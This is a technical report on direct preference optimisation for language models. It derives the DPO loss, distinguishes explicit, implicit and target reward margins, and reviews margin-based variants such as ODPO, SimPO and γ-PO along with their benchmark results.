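# Reward margins and preference-pair distinguishability in direct preference optimisation

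## How DPO learns from pairs, and the three margins in it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to do what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already did.

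RLHF has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then collect comparisons between that model's outputs and use them to fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they use a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. DPO keeps the comparisons but drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, this did not reduce quality. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting.

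In papers on DPO, "margin" refers to the gap between the two responses in a pair, but the word has at least three different meanings. It can be the difference between scores that a rater gave before training, a difference computed from the model's own probabilities during training, or a number that a developer writes into the loss. Arguments about whether close pairs help or hurt are very hard to follow without distinguishing these meanings, and the distinction is easiest to see in the derivation of DPO.

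### From preferences to a reward

Many DPO experiments use preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected 63,967 prompts, sampled four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To turn such ratings into preference pairs, developers take an overall score or the average of the four ratings for each response, and record only which response scored higher. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that a pair with scores of 1 and 5 therefore gets the same label as a pair with scores of 2 and 3.

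The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, connects such labels to rewards. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

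The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of preference, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Only the difference between the two rewards affects the predicted preferences, so adding 10 to both, or any quantity that depends only on the prompt, changes nothing. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore can't show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. If a hundred people compare the same two responses, the split between them reveals the reward gap, but with a single label per pair, an overwhelming preference looks the same as a marginal one. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) designed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* to address this limitation. They note that the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of a preference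 but not its extent.

### From a reward to a model, and back

A model trained on reward alone can drift into text on which the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point. For a given prompt, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

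Here $\pi$ is the model in training (the literature calls it the policy) and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this separation is penalised.

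This problem has an exact solution, at least on paper. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they merge into one. Writing $r$ as $\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$ turns the objective into

$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't sum to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, fixes that. Mathematicians call $Z(x)$ the partition function. With $\pi^*$ as the name for the resulting distribution, the objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best model is $\pi^*$ itself:

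$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The ideal model is the reference model with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ makes the reweighting stronger. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally probable, one of them better by 0.5 units of reward. With $\beta=1$, the ideal model produces the better one 1.6 times as often as the other. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is $e^5$, about 148.

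In practice the formula is hard to use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response anyone could write. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward instead of for the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, because the partition function $Z$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, so the term cancels. This removes the intractable sum and leaves only probabilities that the two models can readily compute. The terms would not cancel if the responses answered different prompts, because the partition functions would differ.

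The first term on the right, with the model in training in place of the ideal one, is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The implicit reward measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. Rafailov and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that this form can represent any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. This shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the ideal model.

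### The loss and its gradient

Putting implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability for each label in the dataset, and DPO trains the model to make those labels as probable as possible. Let $y_w$ be the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, and let $m$ be the implicit margin, the difference between their implicit rewards:

$$m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m)$$

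The loss for the whole dataset is the average over its pairs. Its gradient for a single pair, the direction and size of the update, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

Gradient descent moves against this, so each step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ lies between 0 and 1 and weights the pair. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order by a wide gap, and close to 0 when they put it in the right order by a wide gap. (The gradient in the original paper's main text is the correct one to check this against, since the derivation in the appendix has the two responses swapped.) When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight, the model could degenerate.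 The responses come from a fixed dataset and not from the model as it trains, so a developer can compute the gradient exactly, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, without sampling and scoring new responses.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-probability of the chosen response is 2 nats higher than under the reference model, while that of the rejected response is 3 nats lower. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the chosen response is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected response is about a twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the implicit margin is 0.5. The loss is about 0.474, and the weight is about 0.378. The table lists this pair with others.

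| Gap between the two log-ratios, in nats | Implicit margin at $\beta=0.1$ | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At this $\beta$ the weight falls slowly. The two responses have to move 20 nats apart before the pair loses three quarters of its starting weight, compared with 2 nats at $\beta=1$.

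The margin in the example would also be 0.5 if the chosen response had fallen by 1 nat and the rejected one by 6. The loss depends only on the gap between these changes, so it doesn't prevent both responses from becoming less likely. When the probability of the chosen response falls while its lead over the rejected one grows, this is called likelihood displacement. It matters a good deal for pairs whose two responses are nearly identical.

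Even when the implicit margin is positive, the chosen response can be less probable than the rejected one. If its log-probability under the reference model is 20 nats lower than the rejected response's, a relative gain of 5 nats still leaves it 15 nats lower. This is common. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared average log-probability per token after DPO training and found that the chosen response had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs. Their method, SimPO, is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and uses that per-token average, multiplied by $\beta$, as the implicit reward.

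### Three margins

The explicit margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, where the scores come from a reward model, a judge or a human rater. It is fixed before training starts. A person can also supply the margin directly. Amini and colleagues mention that the raters for Meta's Llama 2 marked their preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better.

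An explicit margin is in the scorer's units, which vary widely between scorers. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for looking inside reward models, was published with measurements on two popular ones. The typical gap between the two responses in a pair was 4 to 10 units for a Skywork reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM (Wang and colleagues), a difference of about a hundredfold. A threshold such as "keep pairs with a margin above 1" would therefore keep most pairs under the Skywork model and almost none under ArmoRM.

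The implicit margin is the $m$ in the loss. It depends on the current model, the reference model and $\beta$, so a pair's margin can change during training. It can be negative, and often is for pairs the model has yet to learn. Terminology varies between papers. *LSC-DPO* (2026) uses "preference margin" only for the gap before multiplication by $\beta$, which would be 5 in the worked example, and calls the product the scaled margin. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) separates explicit from implicit reward margins as this report does. So do Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, but they take absolute values, which discards the sign.

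The sign of a margin can matter. Huang and colleagues describe a pair to which a reward model gave an explicit margin of 6.2, while the language model's implicit margin, by SimPO's formula, was −5.5. The correct answer was the response the reward model had scored lower. When the signs conflict like this, the language model may have something to learn or the label may be bad, and the two margins alone aren't enough to tell which.

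The target margin is a term, usually written $\gamma$ or $\Delta$, that a developer subtracts inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m-\gamma)$$

The target margin $\gamma$ shifts the whole curve. With $\gamma=0.5$, the pair from the worked example has $m-\gamma=0$, so its loss is 0.693 and its weight is 0.5, the same as for a pair with an implicit margin of zero in plain DPO. A larger target margin thus keeps a pair's weight up for longer. The term "target reward margin" comes from Meng and colleagues, who use one value for every pair. Amini and colleagues call theirs an offset and let it grow with the explicit margin, an external score difference. Their offset is the clearest example of one margin affecting another, because a larger explicit margin means the implicit margin has to grow further before the pair loses its influence. Plain DPO has a target margin of zero. Explicit margins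 still determine which response is labelled as chosen, but training uses only their sign.

### Where the implicit margin starts and where it would end

DPO training normally begins with the model as an exact copy of the reference model. The ratio between their probabilities is then 1 for every response, its logarithm is 0, and the implicit margin is 0 for every pair. Every pair therefore starts with the same loss of 0.693 and the same weight of one half, whether its scores are 1 and 5 or 2 and 3.

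Pairs with equal weights can still have different effects, because the weight multiplies the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which varies a great deal from pair to pair. That difference depends on the texts and on how the model represents them, not on anyone's scores. The zero start also means that DPO's implicit margins can't be used to rank and select pairs before training. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem and used SimPO's implicit reward instead, which needs no reference model and so isn't zero at the start.

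If the model reaches the ideal optimum $\pi^*$, the reward equation above holds for both responses, the partition function cancels, and the implicit margin equals the true reward difference. A pair of equally good responses should therefore end with an implicit margin of zero, and a pair with a true difference of 3 should end at 3. In theory, then, the explicit margin should predict the final implicit margin if the scorer is accurate and uses the right scale.

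Real training departs from this in several ways, and the most common involves labels. Suppose a fraction $p$ of raters prefer the first of two responses and the dataset records all of their votes. The average loss for that comparison, $-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$, is lowest where $\sigma(m)=p$. If 73% of raters prefer the first response, the margin settles at about 1, as it would under the Bradley-Terry model. But when the dataset holds one label per pair, or when a reward model always picks the response with the higher score, $p$ is in effect 1. The loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ then keeps falling as $m$ grows and has no minimum. Azar and colleagues made this criticism in 2023. As *SLIME* (2026) summarises their result, the implicit reward under deterministic preferences tends to infinity and the KL penalty stops having any effect. In practice, margins stay finite mostly because the weight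 shrinks and training stops.

Error also comes from the model itself, because the derivation treats $\pi$ as free to take any value on any response, while a real network has a limited number of parameters shared across all responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO then finds only a kind of projection of the true reward onto what the network can express. This can reverse some preferences and even lower the average reward, even when the data cover all responses evenly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) adds that DPO and RLHF share an optimum only under a certain condition. When that condition fails, the ideal RLHF model does not minimise the DPO loss, and DPO converges to a different model.

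Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, drop the Bradley-Terry assumption altogether. They let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ stand for the distributions from which the dataset's chosen and rejected responses come, assume independent draws from each, and derive the model that minimises the DPO loss:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\Big(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

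The log of the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ replaces the reward. DPO therefore favours whatever appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, whatever the reason. If the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so the data contain no signal and the reference model minimises the loss.

So the equality between the implicit margin and the true reward difference is best treated as a reference point for deciding which way a margin should move. It is a poor predictor of the margin measured in a training run.

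### Alike in wording, alike in reward

Two responses can be close by one measure and far apart by another. For example, two responses to a prompt that asks for 348 + 275 might show the same working, but one ends with the correct answer, 623, and the other with 633. A checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one assigns this pair the largest explicit margin it can, even though the texts differ in only one digit.

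This matters to DPO because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), each conditional on the tokens before it. The two responses have the same tokens up to the wrong digit, so those terms cancel in both the implicit margin and the gradient. The update therefore comes only from the digit where they differ and the tokens after it.

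Two good essays on whether a town should close its centre to cars might argue from different concerns, one from the takings of local shops and the other from children's walk to school. If a careful rater gives them the same score, the explicit margin is about zero, and under the Bradley-Terry model a large panel would split evenly. But the essays share hardly a sentence, so almost nothing cancels and the gradient difference runs over hundreds of tokens. If the dataset contains one vote on this pair, DPO will treat it like any other and drive the implicit margin up from zero, where it should stay. The model learns to favour whatever happens to distinguish the chosen essay, such as its economic arguments. Over many such pairs with coin-flip labels, these preferences should roughly cancel, which is the no-signal case in Pan and colleagues' formula, but in a small dataset they may not.

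In the analysis in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the features that two responses share in the model matter more than their spelling. The paper discusses a coding task whose correct answer is `max(xs)`, the largest number in a list. Two wrong answers are `min(xs)` and `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number in the list is negative. Both fail a thorough test, so a pass-or-fail checker gives them the same explicit margin against the correct answer. `min(xs)` is closer to the correct answer in spelling, with only two letters changed, but much further away in what it does, because it returns the smallest number instead of the largest. The other wrong answer shares the correct answer's central idea. Other researchers use the term preference distinguishability for how far apart preferred and non-preferred examples lie in the model's internal representation.

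A pair can therefore be "hard to tell apart" because a rater would score both responses equally, because their texts nearly coincide, or because the model represents them in nearly the same way. The essays would score equally but have different texts, so an experiment that filters out pairs with a small explicit margin removes them. It keeps the addition problem, whose two answers have nearly the same text but different scores. Filtering out pairs with high textual overlap removes the addition problem and keeps the essays.

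### The data and the test behind later experiments

Much of the experimental work on margins uses a recipe that Meng and colleagues popularised. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback, sampled five new responses to each from the model they were about to train, scored the responses with a reward model, and labelled the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest as rejected. They first scored responses with PairRM, a small ranking model, and switching to ArmoRM improved the results significantly. ArmoRM builds on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It rates a response on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines the ratings with weights that depend on the prompt. Pairing the best and worst of five responses gives each prompt the widest explicit margin among its samples, so these datasets tend to have fewer close pairs even before filtering.

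The usual benchmark is AlpacaEval 2. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, respond to the same 805 instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means parity with the baseline. The raw win rate favours longer responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's score against itself ranged from 22.9% when it was asked for concise answers to 64.3% when it was asked for detailed ones. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. With the correction, the same prompts changed the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The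 correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Most results on margins are length-controlled win rates of this kind, which still depend on a single judge's preferences. GPT-4 also produced the original UltraFeedback scores, so when a model trained on those scores gains a few points on AlpacaEval 2, some of the gain may come from fitting the preferences of one family of models more closely.

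## Adding a target margin to the loss

The target margin in the loss can be a constant or can differ from pair to pair. With $t$ as its value, whatever the source, the loss for one pair and the weight on its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m-t), \qquad \text{weight}=\sigma(t-m)$$

Compared with plain DPO, $t$ changes the size of the update but not its direction. Since $m$ is zero for every pair at the start of DPO training, the starting weight is $\sigma(t)$.

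| Implicit margin $m$ | Weight at $t=-1$ | Weight at $t=0$ | Weight at $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.047 |

In plain DPO with $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls to 0.1 once the two log-ratios are about 22 nats apart. Setting $t=1$ raises that gap to about 32 nats, and $t=-1$ lowers it to about 12.

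The weight falls smoothly as $m$ grows and is still one half at $m=t$, so it is too strong to say, as papers often do, that the target margin makes the chosen response lead by "at least" $t$. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which is about preference training making models more confident in false statements, derives SimPO's gradient and describes a strong push that persists until the chosen response leads by $\gamma/\beta$. At that lead, the push is still half its maximum. This adds to the paper's worry that the loss keeps raising the chosen response after it is ahead, whether or not its content is true.

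### Two kinds of target margin

The simplest target margin is a constant. If $t=1$, the reward of the chosen response has to exceed that of the rejected response by the same amount, whichever of the two was chosen.

Other target margins depend on which response won. One example comes from R-DPO, a variant that discourages long answers and that Meng and colleagues use as a baseline. Its target margin is $t=g(y_w)-g(y_l)$, where $g(y)=-\alpha|y|$ is a penalty for each token, so swapping the label flips the sign of $t$. Suppose response A is 100 tokens longer than response B and $\alpha$ is 0.01. Then $t$ is −1 if the rater chose A and +1 if the rater chose B.

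The difference matters when labels are random draws from the Bradley-Terry model. Let $d$ be the true reward of the first response minus that of the second, so that the first wins with probability $p=\sigma(d)$, and let $m$ be the implicit margin of the first over the second. With a target of the form $g_{12}=g(y_1)-g(y_2)$, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(m-g_{12})-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m+g_{12})$$

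This is the ordinary DPO loss with $m-g_{12}$ in place of $m$, so its minimum lies where $\sigma(m-g_{12})=p$, which gives $m=d+g_{12}$. The implicit rewards then equal $r+g$, apart from a shift that depends only on the prompt. The trained model is therefore the one RLHF would ideally reach with reward $r+g$. For R-DPO, this reward is the raters' reward minus 0.01 per token. The multi-objective method MODPO relies on the same property.

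With a constant target the average loss is instead

$$-p\log\sigma(m-t)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m-t)$$

Its derivative is zero where $p\,\sigma(t-m)=(1-p)\,\sigma(t+m)$. That is a quadratic equation in $e^m$, with the solution

$$e^{m}=\frac{(e^{d}-1)+\sqrt{(e^{d}-1)^2+4e^{d-2t}}}{2e^{-t}}$$

| True reward difference $d$ | Best $m$ at $t=-1$ | Best $m$ at $t=0$ | Best $m$ at $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
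| 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 2 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 3 | 3.96 |

When two responses have equal true rewards, their optimal implicit margin stays at zero, because each is preferred equally often and the effects of the target cancel. For every other pair, a positive target makes the optimal margin larger and a negative target makes it smaller. Adding a term to the reward could not produce this pattern. For example, suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At $t=1$, the optimal margin is 1.65 for each neighbouring pair and 2.88 for the outer pair. But a model's implicit margins always add up, so neighbouring margins of 1.65 would make the outer margin 3.30. No model can match all three optima, so training has to compromise between them.

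All this assumes that raters vote many times on each pair, or that the model generalises across many similar pairs. When a dataset has only one label per pair and the model can fit each pair separately, the loss has no minimum for either kind of target, just as in plain DPO. The target margin then affects which pairs still have weight in the gradient when training stops. Most of the experiments below are closer to this case.

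### Offsets from score differences

ODPO (Amini et al., 2024) takes its offset from the explicit margin. Amini and colleagues justify the loss by assuming that each implicit reward has random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution used to model extreme values. The probability that the chosen response has the higher noisy reward is then $\sigma(m)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. ODPO instead maximises the probability that it is higher by more than $t$, which is $\sigma(m-t)$.

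The derivation is correct, but it doesn't model how raters produce labels. At $m=0$ and $t=1$, each response has a 27% chance of leading by more than 1. In the remaining 46% of cases neither does, and because the dataset has no label for that outcome, the optimum in the table moves away from the true difference.

The offset is $t=\alpha\log\delta$, where $\delta$ is the score difference and $\alpha$ is usually 1. The logarithm is negative when $\delta$ is below 1, so close pairs get a smaller target than in plain DPO. With $\alpha=1$ the loss simplifies to

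$$\mathcal{L}=\log\big(1+\delta e^{-m}\big)$$

and the starting weight is $\delta/(1+\delta)$. A pair with a gap of 2 starts at 0.67, a pair with a gap of 1 at 0.5, and a pair with a gap of 0.1 at 0.09. For small gaps the loss is nearly proportional to $\delta$, so ODPO there comes close to simply weighting each pair by its explicit margin.

Amini and colleagues also tried the score difference without the logarithm. This has the form of the second kind of target, with $g$ equal to the score. But in their experiments the labels also come from the scores, so the difference never changes sign.

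"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" mainly tests its method, ODPO, by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored two continuations of each prompt, giving negative ones at most 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. The offset was therefore positive only for pairs with one positive and one negative review. The researchers trained models with many values of $\beta$, sampled twice from each, and plotted positive sentiment against KL divergence from the starting model. They then compared the methods on the Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beats on both measures. ODPO produced all of the front with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs and 66% of it with 7,500. In a similar test on toxic text with GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, DPO made no meaningful difference with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while ODPO cut toxicity almost by half.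 With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO.

The results were less clear in the test with human scores. Amini and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Reddit post summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale, then used GPT-4 to compare ODPO's and DPO's summaries of 100 posts. ODPO's win rate was 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% at five sampling temperatures. With 100 posts, the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors from 50%.

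### One constant for every pair

SimPO, also from 2024, uses one constant $\gamma$, which the developer tunes by trial and error. Meng and colleagues recommend values between 0.5 and 1.5, with $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5. SimPO's implicit reward is an average per token, so with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=2$, the half-weight point is at a lead of 0.5 nats per token.

Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% for a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned from the base version for the study, and from 32.1% to 30.9% for the official instruction-tuned model. As $\gamma$ increased, the model ranked a larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell, and the chosen responses became less probable on average. Raising $\gamma$ can evidently improve ranking accuracy at the expense of answer quality.

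Meng and colleagues mention that statisticians call a term like the target margin a "home advantage", as in a model of football results that gives the home team a fixed bonus. The comparison is a bit strained, because the home team is known before kick-off, whereas SimPO gives the bonus to the losing response, which is known only after the two responses have been compared.

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) found reason to doubt that the margin itself helped. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs labelled by ArmoRM and added a constant margin to DPO, keeping its reference model. The win rate fell steadily as the margin grew, and even the best margin scored 41.7%, against 41.9% without one. When they also divided log-ratios by response length, as SimPO does with log-probabilities, adding the margin lowered the score from 44.3% to 42.8%.

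Their explanation is that $\gamma$ stands in for the missing reference model. With the length normalisation, the DPO margin is

$$\beta\Big(\tfrac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\tfrac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\Big)-\beta\Big(\tfrac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\tfrac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\Big)$$

SimPO keeps the first bracket and replaces the second term with $\gamma$, so it behaves like DPO with an imaginary reference model that favours the chosen response by the same amount in every pair. Zhao and colleagues then tried a weighted mix of the original second term and $\gamma$, which raised the length-normalised score from 44.3% to 47.5%. This is good evidence that the two terms serve the same purpose.

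If this is right, the best $\gamma$ should depend on how far apart the responses already are under the starting model. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ξ-DPO* on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. On low-gap pairs, cutting $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On high-gap pairs, the same cut barely changed it (31.5% to 30.2%). They conclude that low-gap data need a small $\gamma$.

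But the two runs also differed in $\beta$, which was 2 for the low-gap pairs and 10 for the high-gap ones. The half-weight point $\gamma/\beta$ went from 3 down to 0.5 nats per token in the low-gap run and from 0.6 down to 0.1 in the high-gap run. A lead of 3 nats per token means the chosen response's tokens are typically 20 times as probable as the rejected one's, a target that would probably wreck a model on any data. The high-gap run never used a target close to that, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of $\beta$.

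### Targets without a score

ODPO needs a score for every response. Two methods from 2025 set a target for each pair without one.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, compute each pair's target margin from the model's current implicit margins. Their method, γ-PO, chooses the targets in each batch to minimise the loss plus a penalty for departing from equal targets. Minimising the loss alone would push every target down without limit, and hardest for the pairs with the smallest implicit margins. The penalty, whose strength the developer tunes, prevents this. The targets therefore follow an S-shaped curve, above the baseline for pairs with large implicit margins and below it for pairs with implicit margins near zero.

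Sun and colleagues justify adjusting the target as a response to label noise. A small implicit margin suggests that a pair is ambiguous and its label may be wrong, so the model should learn less from it. They compare this to label smoothing, which trains on a blend of the recorded label and its opposite. The comparison works for the gradient, which both changes weaken. But their theorem equates the values of the two losses, and it assumes that the implicit margin is much larger than the adjustment to the target. This excludes the ambiguous pairs with margins near zero, which are the ones that need explaining.

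γ-PO sets the target for each pair using the reward margins of the model being trained. A pair that the model hasn't learned yet therefore looks the same as a mislabelled one, and γ-PO lowers the target for both.

Sun and colleagues tested it on four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the usual setup of five sampled responses per prompt, labelled with ArmoRM. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

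| Model | DPO | DPO with γ-PO | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.8% | 47.8% | 54.3% | 55.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 23.8% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 34.4% | 33.3% | 39.0% |

Most of these gains are between 1 and 3 points, not much more than the reported standard error of 1.2 to 1.5 on the raw win rate. All eight are positive, though, so there is probably a small real effect. The evidence that γ-PO helps with noisy labels is weaker. With 20% of the labels deliberately flipped, SimPO on Mistral scored 24.5% and γ-PO raised this to 25.9%, but ordinary label smoothing reached 25.8%.

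Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, go back to the rater. People are poor at putting a number on how much better one response is, and two raters who agree on the winner may still give inconsistent scores. So a rater sees two preference pairs, possibly with different prompts, and only says which preference is stronger. If A beats B more clearly than C beats D, then the gap between C and D is a lower bound for the gap between A and B. The loss uses it as the target:

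$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}}-m_{\text{weak}}\big)$$

The weaker pair's implicit margin is held constant, so it receives no gradient. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Early versions were unstable, so Chittepu and colleagues clip the target to between zero and a maximum and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

The comparisons were built by either iterative or random sampling. Iterative sampling matches every preference pair with two weaker ones, so all pairs get equal training. Random sampling draws two pairs and trains on the stronger. It therefore changes how often each pair is trained on as well as the target margin, because the strongest pairs are chosen in nearly every draw they appear in and the weakest almost never are.

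The main experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback and derived the comparisons from the dataset's scores. The first column of results gives the share of held-out pairs that the model's implicit rewards ranked correctly. The second gives the win rate over plain DPO according to UltraRM, a reward model trained on the same dataset.

| Training method | Held-out accuracy | UltraRM win rate over DPO | Length-controlled win rate |
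|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Constant margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score difference as target | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Loss multiplied by score difference | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Iterative sampling | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Random sampling | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The constant margin did not improve the length-controlled win rate, as Zhao and colleagues also found. Multiplying the loss by the score difference also favours strong pairs, but it didn't help much either, so favouring strong pairs can't fully explain random sampling's lead. Random sampling's lead over true score differences is small anyway, and the uncertainties in the last column are about 1 point.

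In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 mini made the comparisons for 5,000 preferences. Random sampling reached an UltraRM win rate of 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for score differences. On AlpacaEval 2 the two methods were close, at 11.1% and 10.4%, and both beat plain DPO at 7.7%.

### Targets that a pair can reach

In all the methods so far, each recorded label pushes its pair apart forever, if ever more weakly. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, replaced the label itself. Their method, MMPO, turns the explicit margin $\delta$ into a probability $q=\sigma(k\delta)$ and trains on

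$$\mathcal{L}=-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

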